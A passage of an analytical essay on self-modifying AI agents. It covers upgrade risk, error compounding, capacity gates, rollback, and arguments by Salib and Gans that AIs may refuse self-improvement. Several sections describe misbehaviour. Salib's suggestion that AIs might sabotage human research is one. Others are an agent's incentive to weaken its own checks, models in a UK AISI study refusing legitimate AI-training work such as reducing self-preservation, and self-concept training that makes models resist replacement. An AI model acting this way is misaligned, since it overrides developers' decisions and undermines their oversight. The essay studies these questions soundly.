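The successor's policy doesn't appear on the right-hand side of the formula, so every successor looks equally good. An ignorant hospital agent would rate a successor that orders the right drugs no higher than one that never orders anything. It might be willing to damage its own circuitry, because it expects to go on acting as it does now. Everitt and colleagues point out that such an agent could have an accurate model of the world, and know that it can modify itself, yet still use the wrong formula.

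A reassuring theorem applies to realistic agents. If such an agent starts with the best policy by its own utility function and beliefs, every policy it later adopts will do as well as the original would have done. If a successor would act worse in some situation that the agent thinks could arise, choosing it would have a lower expected utility than keeping the present policy, so the agent won't choose it. The same argument applies to the successor's own choice of successor, and so on. A successor might still behave badly in situations that the agent will never reach.

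Like the tiling theorems, this theorem doesn't cover botched upgrades or most of the reasons to upgrade, because the agent knows what each modification will do and already has the best possible policy. The agent's beliefs must also be correct for the changes to be safe in fact, not just by its own estimate.

Even this agent might make itself less competent. A learner sometimes has to try actions that look inferior, in case its beliefs about the world are wrong. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore, because these experiments usually lower expected utility. It could then keep a mistaken belief even though one small experiment would have corrected it.

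### Learning algorithms that ignore self-damage

Some common learning algorithms behave like the ignorant agent. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) introduced a small test in which an agent has to cross a grid to reach gold, with a flask of whisky on the way. Drinking the whisky earns a small reward, but afterwards most of the agent's moves are random.

In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) trained four algorithms on a smaller version of the grid, where the random moves tended to lead away from the gold. Q-learning, one of the best-known reinforcement learning methods, learned to drink the whisky. It values each action as if it will take the best available action at every later step, which here means walking straight to the gold however drunk it is. It still headed for the whisky after 100 million training steps, and Langlois and Everitt proved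 that it converges on the policy that would be best if nothing ever interfered with its actions.

A method called Virtual Sarsa made the same mistake because it assumes it will carry out the moves it selects. Empirical Sarsa, which learns from the moves it actually makes, avoided the whisky, and so did an evolutionary method that compares the total rewards of whole policies. The original study had attributed the mistake to algorithms that learn about a different policy from the one they follow. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it learns about its own policy but still drinks the whisky.

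Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave four language models a text version of this test without explaining the rules, and all of them scored close to the estimated maximum of 45. But the study reports only the total reward, and drinking the whisky also earns a reward, so the scores don't show whether the models avoided it or drank it and still reached the gold.

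### How a small error can grow

Realistic agents avoid the ignorant agent's mistake, but no real agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the model of Everitt and colleagues and allowed four imperfections:

- The agent may choose an action that is slightly worse than the best one.
- Its utility function may differ slightly from the correct one.
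- Its beliefs about the results of its actions may be slightly wrong.
- It may discount the future too steeply.

They proved that only the first of these can make the damage from self-modification grow over time.

Suppose the agent's first choice, which includes its choice of successor, is worth at most ε less than the best one. A loss of δ that it will suffer from step *t* onwards counts for only γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>δ at the start. An agent that may overlook a loss of ε today may therefore overlook a loss of ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup> at step *t*. It can't lose more than everything available from then on, which is 1/(1 − γ), so the greatest expected loss is

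min(ε/γ<sup>*t*−1</sup>, 1/(1 − γ)).

With ε at 0.01, this limit rises as follows.

| Step | Greatest loss if γ = 0.99 (out of 100) | Greatest loss if γ = 0.9 (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 51 | 0.017 | 1.9 |
| 67 | 0.019 | 10 |
| 101 | 0.027 | 10 |
| 501 | 1.5 | 10 |
| 918 | 100 | 10 |

The patient agent can lose everything after about 917 steps, and the impatient one by step 67. Impatience makes this worse because the agent gives less weight to later damage when it chooses.

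Tětek and colleagues constructed a policy that comes close to this limit. If the hospital agent followed it, making one decision a day with γ at 0.99, the agent would order correctly for 917 days and then never order anything again. Discounted to the first day, everything lost after day 917 is worth 0.99<sup>917</sup> × 100, or just under 0.01 units. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 could therefore choose this future over a flawless one.

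The same tolerance allows rare disasters that happen early. A successor with a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 99 units on its second day has an expected loss of 0.0099 units, so the agent might accept it.

By its own standards, the agent gave up almost nothing, less than 0.01 units out of 100. If it really cares that little about the third year, it has no reason to regret its choice. Tětek and colleagues, however, are concerned about designers who care about the long term and add discounting only because planning far ahead is too difficult to compute. The hospital's patients, for example, will need their drugs on day 918 as much as on day 1.

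An agent that can't modify itself is safer here only if its errors stay below ε in every situation it meets. On day 918 it would consider the day's order afresh, see that ordering nothing loses far more than 0.01 units, and place the order. A self-modifying agent might by then have replaced the procedure that would have kept it from ordering nothing. The harm therefore arises because one slightly careless decision can determine how careful all later decisions are.

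### Errors that stay the same size

The other three imperfections don't grow this way. If an agent optimises perfectly but has slightly wrong beliefs, every successor it accepts is also optimal by those beliefs. The limit on its losses is the same at step 1,000 as at step 1, and the same as for an agent that can't modify itself.

That limit may still be very high. With γ at 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the utility function can reduce the agent's utility by at most 2 units out of 100. For an error of one percentage point in the agent's beliefs at each step, the upper limit on the loss is 99.5 units. Tětek and colleagues show that such losses can be real with a case that is easy to apply to the hospital. Each day the agent uses one of two storage systems, and if a system fails while in use, the agent can never gain any more utility. It believes that each has a 1 per cent daily chance of failing,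 but one never fails and the other has a 2 per cent chance. The agent sees no difference between them, so it may use the bad one every day and lose about two thirds of its expected utility.

So an agent with poor beliefs may do very badly, but the option to self-modify isn't the cause. This conclusion also assumes that the error in the agent's beliefs stays within the same limit whatever changes it makes. An upgrade that makes the agent worse at learning could break that assumption.

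### Random errors and correction

The 917-step result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues say real agents needn't do so badly. Their agent can make any modification at any time, and nobody can correct it. Real systems have less freedom, although Tětek and colleagues suggest even a limited power of self-modification might become almost unlimited over a long period.

Random errors could be less damaging than errors that always fall in the worst place, but the evidence is mixed. For mistakes in utility and belief, Tětek and colleagues found examples where randomness reduces the harm only by a constant factor. In the utility example, random errors of 0.01 caused an average loss of 0.5 units, compared with at most 2 in the worst case. They left open the case of random mistakes in choosing actions, the kind that can grow.

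Random mistakes matter much less if the agent can test each change and reject the bad ones. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses an acceptance rule that limits the chance of ever adopting a change whose gain is smaller than a chosen minimum. With a minimum gain of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, four accepted changes would add at least 0.2 in total, barring a rare wrong acceptance. The guarantee covers only a limited number of decisions and requires the tasks to keep coming from the same distribution. The rule also has to reject small improvements, so an agent that already scores above 0.95 can't use it to improve further.

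The ability to correct errors makes an even bigger difference. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ruining itself at each step. If the damage is permanent, the agent has a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps intact. If someone repairs the damage after ten steps on average, the agent spends only about 1 per cent of its time broken. Tětek and colleagues also proved that, wherever the agent's first policy is still within ε of the best, the agent loses at most ε by going back to it and could recover far more, which is a reason to keep the old version.

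An agent may not be able to protect itself by remembering that it makes mistakes, because any reasoning about its own carelessness would be subject to the same carelessness. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that can reason about their own limits more precisely than about the rest of the world, and ask whether such agents would be more reluctant to modify themselves.

### When a learner outgrows its evidence

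Correction works only if the agent can still learn from it. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, show how a series of seemingly beneficial changes can undermine this ability. Their agent makes a change whenever it can prove that the change will immediately raise its utility, which it calculates from limited evidence.

One of their examples uses polynomials. Suppose the hospital agent predicts from the day's temperature, *x*, whether demand will surge. It predicts a surge whenever

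*w*<sub>0</sub> + *w*<sub>1</sub>*x* + … + *w*<sub>*d*</sub>*x*<sup>*d*</sup>

is positive, and it learns the numbers *w* from past days. If the degree *d* is 1, the agent can learn only a single cut-off, such as a surge on every day above 25 degrees. Each increase in the degree allows the prediction to switch once more as the temperature rises. With 20 past days at different temperatures, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any record at all, even one that came from tossing a coin. An agent that judges itself by how well it fits the record may keep raising the degree, and its score will never get worse. In the coin-toss case, its predictions for new days will be right only half the time.

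Statisticians measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of cases for which a family of predictors can match every possible pattern of yes and no answers. For the polynomials it is *d* + 1. Wang and colleagues proved that a self-modifying agent keeps a standard guarantee of reliable learning if and only if the VC dimension of all the predictors it could reach through its modifications, taken together, is finite. The guarantee is that for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, some fixed number of examples will be enough to bring the agent, with that confidence, within that margin of the best predictor in its family, whatever process generates the examples.

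The words "taken together" matter because limits on each successor separately don't limit the agent. A successor that contains one fixed rule and can't learn anything has a VC dimension of 0, the lowest possible. But there are about a million possible patterns of surges over 20 days, and an agent with one such successor for each pattern could look at the record and become the one that fits. That agent would be as flexible as the polynomial of degree 19.

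A change can also leave a learner with too little flexibility. Wang and colleagues consider the task of learning a cut-off that could be any whole number. This is an easy problem, with a VC dimension of 1, but an agent that moves to hardware with a small fixed memory may no longer be able to solve it. With only 100 internal states, for instance, it can represent at most 100 cut-offs, however many examples it sees.

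*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the capacity result to correction. An agent whose flexibility has grown without limit may fit every correction it receives without learning anything general. If a pharmacist points out that the agent ordered too little insulin on one hot day, it could change its forecast only for that exact temperature. Its record would then contain no mistakes, but it would be just as likely to run short on the next hot day.

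### A test with two parts

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept a change only if it passes two tests, which they call the Two-Gate rule. The capacity test requires the new predictors to belong to a family chosen in advance, with a VC dimension of at most *K*. The validation test uses examples that the agent kept out of training, and requires

new error ≤ old error − (2ε<sub>V</sub> + τ).

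Here ε<sub>V</sub> is a margin large enough that, with high probability, every predictor in the family has a measured error within ε<sub>V</sub> of its true error. The margin appears twice because the old predictor may be better than measured and the new one may be worse. The number τ is the smallest real improvement worth accepting.

Suppose ε<sub>V</sub> is 2 percentage points, τ is 1 point and the old predictor was wrong on 20 per cent of the held-out examples. To be accepted, the new one must be wrong on at most 15 per cent. The old predictor's true error is then at least 18 per cent and the new one's is at most 17, so the change reduces true error by at least 1 point. If the best predictor in the family has a true error of 10 per cent and the agent starts with one at 20 per cent, it can accept at most ten changes.

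The capacity limit also guards against false progress from trying many useless changes and keeping the lucky ones. Because the margin covers every predictor in the family at once, the agent can reuse the same held-out examples for any number of changes. But it has to choose the family and the thresholds before it sees those examples.

Ignoring a constant factor, the rule needs about 32,000 held-out examples for a margin of 2 points with 95 per cent confidence if *K* is 10, and about 2.5 million if *K* is 1,000. Large neural networks are far more flexible than that, yet they often predict new cases well. Wang and colleagues accept this, and attribute it to features of the training methods and the data that worst-case theory leaves out. An agent that breaks their capacity condition loses a guarantee but may still learn well. Their proof that an agent will expand without limit also assumes that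 its utility includes a bonus for flexibility itself. In the polynomial example, an agent that cared only about fitting its 20 days would have no reason to go beyond degree 19.

The guarantee also requires new cases to come from the same source as the old ones. An agent may change that source by acting on its predictions. If the hospital agent's larger orders encourage doctors to prescribe more, its held-out examples no longer represent the demand it will face.

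Like any check that an agent can rewrite, the rule also needs protection from the agent, because the agent has a reason to weaken the capacity limit whenever it blocks a change that would raise the agent's utility. Wang and colleagues suggest putting the gate where the agent can't change it. They also suggest requiring every change to the gate to preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have solved the problem.

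## When is it rational to refuse an upgrade?

Even a well-protected gate will let some bad upgrades through, so an agent still has to decide whether an upgrade is worth the remaining risk.

### The break-even rule

The following model is an illustration. An upgrade succeeds with probability 1 − *p* and raises the value of the agent's prospects by a proportion *g*. Otherwise it fails and destroys a proportion *L* of that value. An agent that maximises expected value should accept the upgrade if

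(1 − *p*)*g* > *pL*,

or equivalently if *p* is less than *g*/(*g* + *L*).

In the first expected-utility example, utility could rise from 50 to 60 or fall to 10, so *g* was 0.2 and *L* was 0.8. With these values, the rule allows up to a 20 per cent chance of failure.

A smaller gain justifies much less risk. If a successful upgrade adds 5 per cent and a failed one destroys everything, the agent should accept only if the chance of ruin is below about 4.8 per cent. In the earlier calculation, an upgrade approved by the independent judge still had a 9 per cent chance of being bad. If every bad upgrade were ruinous, the agent should refuse that upgrade. Approval from two such judges with unrelated errors reduced that chance to about 2 per cent, which is low enough to accept.

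### Repeating the gamble

At a 2 per cent risk of ruin, each upgrade multiplies the agent's expected value by 0.98 × 1.05, or 1.029. The agent therefore has the same reason to accept the hundredth upgrade as the first.

| Upgrades | Chance of having survived | Value if it survives | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 82% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 35 | 49% | 5.5 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 13% | 131 | 17 |

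After 100 upgrades, the expected value is about 17 times what the agent started with, but the agent has probably destroyed itself. The average is high because the 13 per cent of agents that survive are worth 131 times as much as they were at the start. An agent that cares only about expected value has made no mistake by its own standards, and if the offers never end, it will keep accepting them until one destroys it.

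A risk-averse agent gives less weight to each further gain, so it may refuse an upgrade. How risk-averse it has to be depends on the sizes of the gain and the risk. Suppose each upgrade has a 98 per cent chance of increasing value by 5 per cent and a 2 per cent chance of total ruin. An agent whose utility is the square root of the value still accepts, because 0.98 × √1.05 is slightly more than 1. If its utility is the cube root, it refuses the first upgrade. An agent with logarithmic utility refuses any chance of total ruin, however small, but would accept a 2 per cent chance of losing 90 per cent of its value in return for the same 5 per cent gain.

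An agent whose goal has a ceiling may accept early upgrades and refuse later ones. The hospital agent can't do better than supply every drug its patients need. If it meets 90 per cent of their needs and an upgrade could raise this to 94.5, the 2 per cent risk of ruin reduces the expected level to 92.6, which is still an improvement, so it should accept. Once it meets 99 per cent, even an upgrade that would make it perfect has an expected level of only 98, so it should refuse.

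A ceiling doesn't always have this effect. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2017) recounts Bostrom's argument that an AI told to make exactly a million paperclips could never be certain it had counted correctly, and might use ever more resources to check. Such an agent might also accept a risky upgrade that improved its counting, because the paperclips would still exist if the upgrade ruined it. The hospital agent has more to lose, because its patients will still need drugs in the future.

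Shrinking gains can also make an expected-value maximiser stop upgrading. If each upgrade carries a 2 per cent chance of total ruin, the agent needs a gain of at least 2.04 per cent to accept it. If the first upgrade adds 5 per cent and each later gain is a twentieth smaller than the one before, the agent should accept 18 upgrades and refuse the nineteenth. Its chance of surviving all 18 is about 70 per cent.

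All of this assumes the agent knows *g*, *p* and *L*. An imperfect optimiser may get the calculation slightly wrong, and its errors can compound as it modifies itself. Saving an earlier version would reduce *L*.

### Salib's argument

Omohundro and Bostrom expected most agents to have reason to improve themselves. The legal scholar Peter Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to. He starts from the standard argument that a highly capable AI would threaten people if its goals conflicted with theirs, because it would compete with them for resources and resist being switched off. He then argues that a more capable successor would threaten the AI that made it in the same way.

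An AI might try to avoid this by giving its successor the same goal. Salib considers a paperclip-making AI whose training rewarded it only for the paperclips it made itself. If it trains a successor with a copy of that reward, the successor will benefit only from its own paperclips, and the two will compete for steel.

They could instead share a single reward, but an AI can learn a goal that only coincided with the reward during training. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI earned rewards for opening chests and needed a key for each one. Keys were always scarcer than chests in training, so it learned to collect every key. It kept doing so in a new environment with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

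The paperclip AI might similarly have learned to value bending metal, while its successor learns to value casting it. The successor might make more paperclips, but the original would regard the successor as a failure. The original couldn't easily give the successor its own learned goal, because that goal would be spread across billions of weights in a form nobody knows how to read.

Salib argues that what an AI does will depend on the order in which it becomes able to improve itself, recognise the risk, and align a successor (make sure that the successor shares its goals).

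| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Danger to people, at first sight |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves, then pauses until it can align successors | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without a pause | High |
| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align successors | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
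| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

He thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because easier abilities should come first. To recognise the risk, an AI needs to understand that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it needs the same understanding and must also be very good at machine-learning research. Alignment should be harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable system than one that is both capable and aligned.

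Salib finds the orders in which alignment comes before self-improvement less dangerous than they look. They would be likely only if alignment were easier than improving AI. People can already improve AI, so in that case they would probably solve alignment soon.

He predicts from the third order that progress will pause at roughly human level, "at least if AIs have their way". An AI at that level would understand the danger but couldn't yet remove it. The pause would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

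### Gans's economic model

Gans had reached a similar conclusion in the earlier paper, published in *AI & Society* in 2026. In his model, every agent has a certain strength and can take all the resources of anyone weaker. A paperclip-making AI starts with no strength but can use resources to gain more. If each increase in strength brings in more resources than it uses, the AI keeps gaining strength until it has taken everything.

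Gans then assumes that an AI can improve itself only by creating specialist AIs with goals of their own, and that it can gain power only through a specialist in gaining power. That specialist would become stronger than its maker and take its maker's resources to gain still more power. The first AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It would still create specialists in research, because they don't gain power and it can withhold resources from them.

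The result depends heavily on the first assumption, which Salib considers highly debatable. Gans agrees that the danger returns if an AI can improve itself directly and commit its later self to its original goals. The model therefore gives one set of conditions under which an AI would restrain itself, but does not show that real AIs will meet them.

### What carries over to competence

Both arguments concern goals more than competence. They are mainly about a successor that becomes more capable and works against the agent that made it, rather than one that becomes less capable.

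Salib's point about the order of abilities carries over quite well if the third ability is checking that a successor is still competent. An agent that can make upgrades and understands that they may damage it, but can't yet check them properly, has a reason to wait. But it wouldn't need to put off every type of upgrade. It could already use proofs to protect parts of its scaffold, as Amin's checker does, while refusing changes to its weights that might damage its judgement.

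An upgrade that makes an agent less competent but leaves its goals unchanged doesn't create a rival. If the hospital agent becomes worse at forecasting demand, its successor still wants patients to have their drugs, so it has good reason to accept a repair once it understands what went wrong. When a reader of Salib's shorter online version suggested that an AI could keep backups and reverse any harmful change, Salib replied that a successor with new goals wouldn't want to go back. But a successor that kept the old goals would want to reverse the change, unless the upgrade had also damaged its ability to recognise the fault.

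The loss *L* is therefore usually smaller when an upgrade reduces only the agent's competence than when it changes the agent's goals, so the case for refusing is weaker. Gans's result applies least here, because it depends on a struggle for resources that a merely incompetent successor would have no reason to start and would probably lose.

### Rivals who upgrade anyway

In the cases so far, an agent that refuses an upgrade gives up only the possible gain. It could lose more if a rival may overtake it. Suppose an upgrade offers a 5 per cent gain with a 10 per cent chance of ruin. Its expected value is 0.945, so the agent should normally refuse and keep its present value of 1. But if refusing would leave a 6 per cent chance of losing everything to a rival, and upgrading would remove that threat, refusing is worth only 0.94, so the agent should accept the upgrade.

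Competition also affects which agents have successors. If 99 out of 100 agents refuse a dangerous upgrade and one accepts, the next generation comes from the one that accepted, which may have done so because it underestimated the risk.

Salib acknowledges that an arms race could push AIs to improve themselves against their individual interests, but thinks they might cooperate better than people do. They could show each other their code, and an AI could predict an exact copy of itself. The program DupocBot cooperates with its copy in a similar way. The first AIs able to improve themselves would also be few. Salib suggests that they might sabotage human research to stop people from building anything more capable.

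This last suggestion would require AIs to act together against their developers, which is a much stronger claim than saying that each AI would prefer not to upgrade. Careful developers face the same problem of competition. Gans (2025), in *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, finds that even a developer whose funders cared more about safety than profit couldn't minimise the harm from products that less restrained firms might release.

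### Safer ways to improve

An agent that refuses one upgrade can look for another. Readers who replied to Salib's online version suggested faster processors, better tools such as search engines, narrow AIs for particular jobs, and copies that the agent deletes after each task. One pointed out that people already improve themselves with medication and deliberate practice, mostly without great harm. In another example, the paperclip AI in Gans's model is willing to create research specialists.

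Safer upgrades can be as valuable as riskier ones even if each adds less. If each of 100 upgrades adds 3 per cent and has a 0.1 per cent chance of ruin, the expected value at the end is about 17 times the starting value, as in the earlier series. But the chance of survival is 90 per cent, compared with 13 per cent in the earlier series.

Salib agreed that some improvements carry less risk, but thought these were less likely to transform what an AI can do. He also doubted that anyone could be sure which improvements were safe. Even running the same system much faster might change its priorities, because it would face different opportunities and struggle to deal with a slow world. Copies could become rivals if each valued only its own work.

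For competence, the case for tools is stronger. A calculator leaves the agent's judgement unchanged, so the agent can compare the calculator's answers with its own before relying on it. A faulty calculator is also easy to remove. The agent might come to rely on a tool that fails in unusual cases, but it would still have the faculties it needs to notice the failures.

An agent might also refuse an upgrade only temporarily. An upgrade with a 5 per cent gain and a 10 per cent chance of ruin isn't worth accepting today, but it would be if further study reduced the chance of ruin to 2 per cent. Salib's argument allows for this, since the AI he describes starts improving itself again once it has solved alignment. He expects the wait to be long because the AI would have to solve alignment without first becoming more capable. An agent worried only about competence could often resume much sooner,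 because it could test one type of upgrade at a time instead of solving a general problem.

### What models do now

These arguments are about an AI that makes its own decisions, but at present laboratories decide whether to train and release a new model. A model can still affect the outcome by refusing to help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), researchers at the UK AI Security Institute tested whether models would refuse by asking four of them to act as research assistants at a simulated AI company. The models were asked to help monitor or change an AI's behaviour, for example by writing training data, and in some cases that AI was the model itself.

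Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused. Sometimes they objected that they shouldn't help train themselves and that people should approve and oversee such work. They also refused some tasks because they disagreed with the aim, such as making models less inclined to preserve themselves. GPT-5 and the older Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often.

If Salib's argument is right, we would expect a model to refuse more often when it is working on its own replacement. Souly and colleagues found that this made no difference to the overall refusal rate. The purpose of the research mattered far more, and the models were much more willing to help with ordinary aims such as better mathematics. They also found no sabotage, which is some evidence against Salib's suggestion that AIs might secretly obstruct research. But when asked, the models could often tell these scenarios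 from real use, and they might behave differently when the stakes are real.

*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) found that a model's attitude to change depends on what it has learned to call "I". Hao and Ho first asked five openly available models how they would set up a more capable successor, and in 96 per cent of answers the models chose one that would follow the human operator. They then trained versions of each model on short statements about what it was, such as its exact weights, its goal or its whole family of models. The statements expressed no wish to survive or resist change.

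Versions that identified with their weights became 45 percentage points more likely to reject a plan to replace those weights and delete every copy. But they approved a plan to shut them down 74 per cent of the time when an identical copy would be left running elsewhere. Versions that identified with their goal, preferences or family chose to make a successor a continuation of themselves in 43 to 48 per cent of answers.

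Training can therefore produce the protective attitude Salib describes, but it can also make a model more interested in having a successor. The experiment provides little evidence about competence risk, because the scenarios about replacing the weights ruled out any difference in performance. The models also couldn't refuse to build the successor, and all their choices were hypothetical.

Models can already upgrade themselves in some ways. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026) reports that a model with 27 billion weights diagnosed one of its own failures and edited its weights in a single conversation, with no training. Its accuracy on 490 problems it had never seen rose by 6.6 percentage points. This result doesn't show that the model weighed the risk or would have refused a worse upgrade.

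The three abilities seem to be arriving in roughly the order Salib expected. He noted that GPT-4 could explain the danger that one AI might pose to another but wasn't yet very good at machine-learning research. Claude Mythos Preview has since far outdone skilled researchers in Anthropic's test of speeding up training code, and nobody has a general solution to alignment. Yet the predicted plateau hasn't appeared. One reason is that people decide whether to upgrade, which Salib allowed for. Another is that a model can explain a risk when asked without treating it as a reason to hold back.

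A laboratory also has less to lose from a failed upgrade than a lone agent does. If a new model turns out worse than the old one, the laboratory has wasted the cost of training it but can keep using the old one. So it may be rational for the laboratory to take a risk that an agent should refuse if it can't return to its earlier version.

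## How much do backups, sandboxes and trial periods help?

Economists have studied the value of being able to reverse a decision, mostly by looking at irreversible ones. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop wilderness whose value is still uncertain. Development is permanent, but people who preserve the land can still develop it later. Preservation therefore has an extra value, because it lets them act on what they learn in the meantime. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year.

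Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. According to the OECD's discussion of cost-benefit analysis, it requires uncertainty, an irreversible choice and an opportunity to learn more. It doesn't require a dislike of risk, so it matters even to an agent that cares only about expected value. A 1994 book by Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck popularized the related idea that a firm may do better to postpone an investment it can't undo, even if the expected profit is positive. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) discusses how the two ideas are connected.

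Suppose an upgrade has a 60 per cent chance of giving the hospital agent one extra unit of utility a month for ten months, and a 40 per cent chance of giving it one unit less a month over the same period. The agent can find out which within one month.

| Choice | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Upgrade now, with no way back | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Wait a month for evidence, then upgrade only if it is good | 0.6 × 9 = 5.4 |
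| Upgrade now, and go back after a month if it is bad | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 1 = 5.6 |

The agent should upgrade now if it can undo the upgrade, but otherwise it should wait, even though upgrading now has a positive expected gain.

Waiting helps only if the agent can learn about the upgrade in the meantime. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning" and points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed it. If the agent could learn about the upgrade only by making it, waiting would gain nothing, and even the irreversible upgrade would be worth taking. People often have to make a change to their own minds to find out what it does. An agent can instead copy itself, upgrade the copy and watch what happens while the original stays unchanged.

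### What a trial is worth

A trial can make it worth accepting an upgrade that the agent should otherwise refuse. Suppose an upgrade adds 1 per cent to the value of the agent's prospects if it works, but has a 2 per cent chance of destroying everything. Its expected value is 0.98 × 1.01, or about 0.99, compared with 1 for declining it, so without a trial the agent should refuse.

Now suppose that a trial on a copy costs 0.1 per cent of the agent's value and catches 95 per cent of failures before they do any harm. The chance of ruin falls to 0.1 per cent, and the expected value is

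0.98 × 1.01 + 0.019 × 1 + 0.001 × 0 − 0.001 ≈ 1.008.

The agent should now run the trial and adopt the upgrade if it passes. With these figures, the trial is worthwhile if it catches more than 56 per cent of failures. Even a very strict trial that caught 95 per cent of failures but wrongly rejected three quarters of good upgrades would still benefit the agent slightly on average.

A backup reduces the damage from a failed upgrade. If the agent could undo the failure and lose only 1 per cent of its value, it could accept almost a 50 per cent chance of failure for the same 1 per cent gain. Without a backup, the limit is about 1 per cent.

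### What rollback requires

Rollback can fail in several ways, most simply when nobody notices the fault. Anand's edited model scored the same on the exam as before, so a system that monitored only that score would have had no reason to restore the original. Models also have trouble detecting faults in their own memories. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites a finding that even the best models detect only about 55 per cent of the time that a stored memory is no longer valid.

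Gradual decline is easy to miss if the agent compares each version only with the one before. A gate that tolerates a loss of one point per upgrade could allow a loss of 30 points over 30 upgrades. To prevent this, *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes comparing each version's important abilities with those of a fixed reference version. Replacing the reference would require a separate test.

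Once someone has noticed a fault, something the upgrade hasn't damaged has to decide whether to undo it. Lonkar notes that an upgrade can change the source of later evidence, for example by altering which documents an agent retrieves or how its answers look to an evaluator. In Lonkar's simulation, a gate can fail if it relies on an evaluator that overrates some upgrades. A person, an unmodified copy or an automatic trigger can make the decision, provided the upgraded agent can't control the evidence they rely on.

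Rollback also requires an intact version to restore. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its earlier working agents in an archive, but this is unusual. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memories, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. Backups can also contain the fault. If an agent saves itself once a week and keeps the last four versions, a fault that takes two months to show will be in all four by then.

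Faults can also spread beyond the agent that developed them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) observes that developers can roll back a bad change to weights, but a corrupted skill in a shared library spreads to other users. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds that affected descendants can be recovered only if someone has found them.

Finally, restoring an agent doesn't undo what it did in the world. If the hospital agent ordered too little insulin, going back to an earlier version won't help the patients who have already missed their doses. Rollback can also cause new harm. If staff restore Monday's version on Wednesday, it will have no memory of Tuesday's orders and may place them again. *Always-On Agents* describes the same problem with payments. A restored agent often words its requests slightly differently, so other systems treat them as new. The remedy is to keep a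 record of irreversible actions that the rollback doesn't erase, and to have the agent check it before acting.

### Repairing damage without a backup

An agent with no intact backup has to try to repair itself. *EtCon* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a second stage of training that helps a model use newly edited facts when it writes complete answers. One of the models had collapsed after 1,000 edits with AlphaEdit. Its score on C-Eval, a broad exam in Chinese, had fallen from 79.5 to 23.0, and its score for answering questions in a conversation from 70.1 to 0. The extra training did not change either score.

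The second stage used reinforcement learning, and the collapsed model probably produced almost no answers worth rewarding. A milder editing method had lowered the conversation score only to 38.7, and the extra training brought it back up to 46.6. Li and colleagues designed this stage to strengthen new facts, so a method meant for repair might do better. But loading a saved copy of the original weights would have restored every lost ability at once.

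Repair can be difficult even when the changes are in plain text. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes down short skills after each round of tasks and reads all of them in later rounds. With three handwritten skills, the agent solved 46 per cent of 50 tasks that involved operating a computer through typed commands. It then added its own skills. After three rounds it had 105 skills and solved 62 per cent of the tasks, but after five rounds it had 179 and solved only 50 per cent.

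Shang and colleagues attribute much of the fall to faulty skills that influenced later ones. For example, one skill for resolving conflicts in Git, a system that tracks changes to code, led to two more in the next round. After the researchers deleted the original, the other two remained, and the agent kept failing four of seven Git tasks in a separate test.

Shang and colleagues then tried to clean up the final collection. Deleting the eight skills they had identified as sources of harm recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost. Deleting everything derived from those skills as well recovered 6.7 points, but this required a complete record of which skills the agent had read when it wrote each new one. Existing skill libraries don't keep such records. They conclude that the contamination is irreversible.

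This conclusion applies to removing skills selectively. The agent's weights never changed, so a saved copy of the skills from the third round would have restored the agent to its third-round state. Restoring that copy would also have discarded the 74 skills added since, including any good ones, and someone would have had to recognise that the third round was the best. Some of the loss that no cleanup could recover may also have been due to chance, because each score has a margin of error of about 15 points either way and the highest of five scores is likely to have been helped by luck.

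Checking skills before the agent could use them worked much better. In another run, each new skill had to pass a format check, a trial on separate tasks and a review by a language model. The agent then used the skill only if it improved results alongside the others. The score rose in every round and reached 72 per cent with 37 skills. Without the combined test, the agent used 58 skills and scored 64 per cent, so some skills that seemed harmless alone did harm when combined, as the edits to Anand's five layers had.

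### Spreading an error budget over many upgrades

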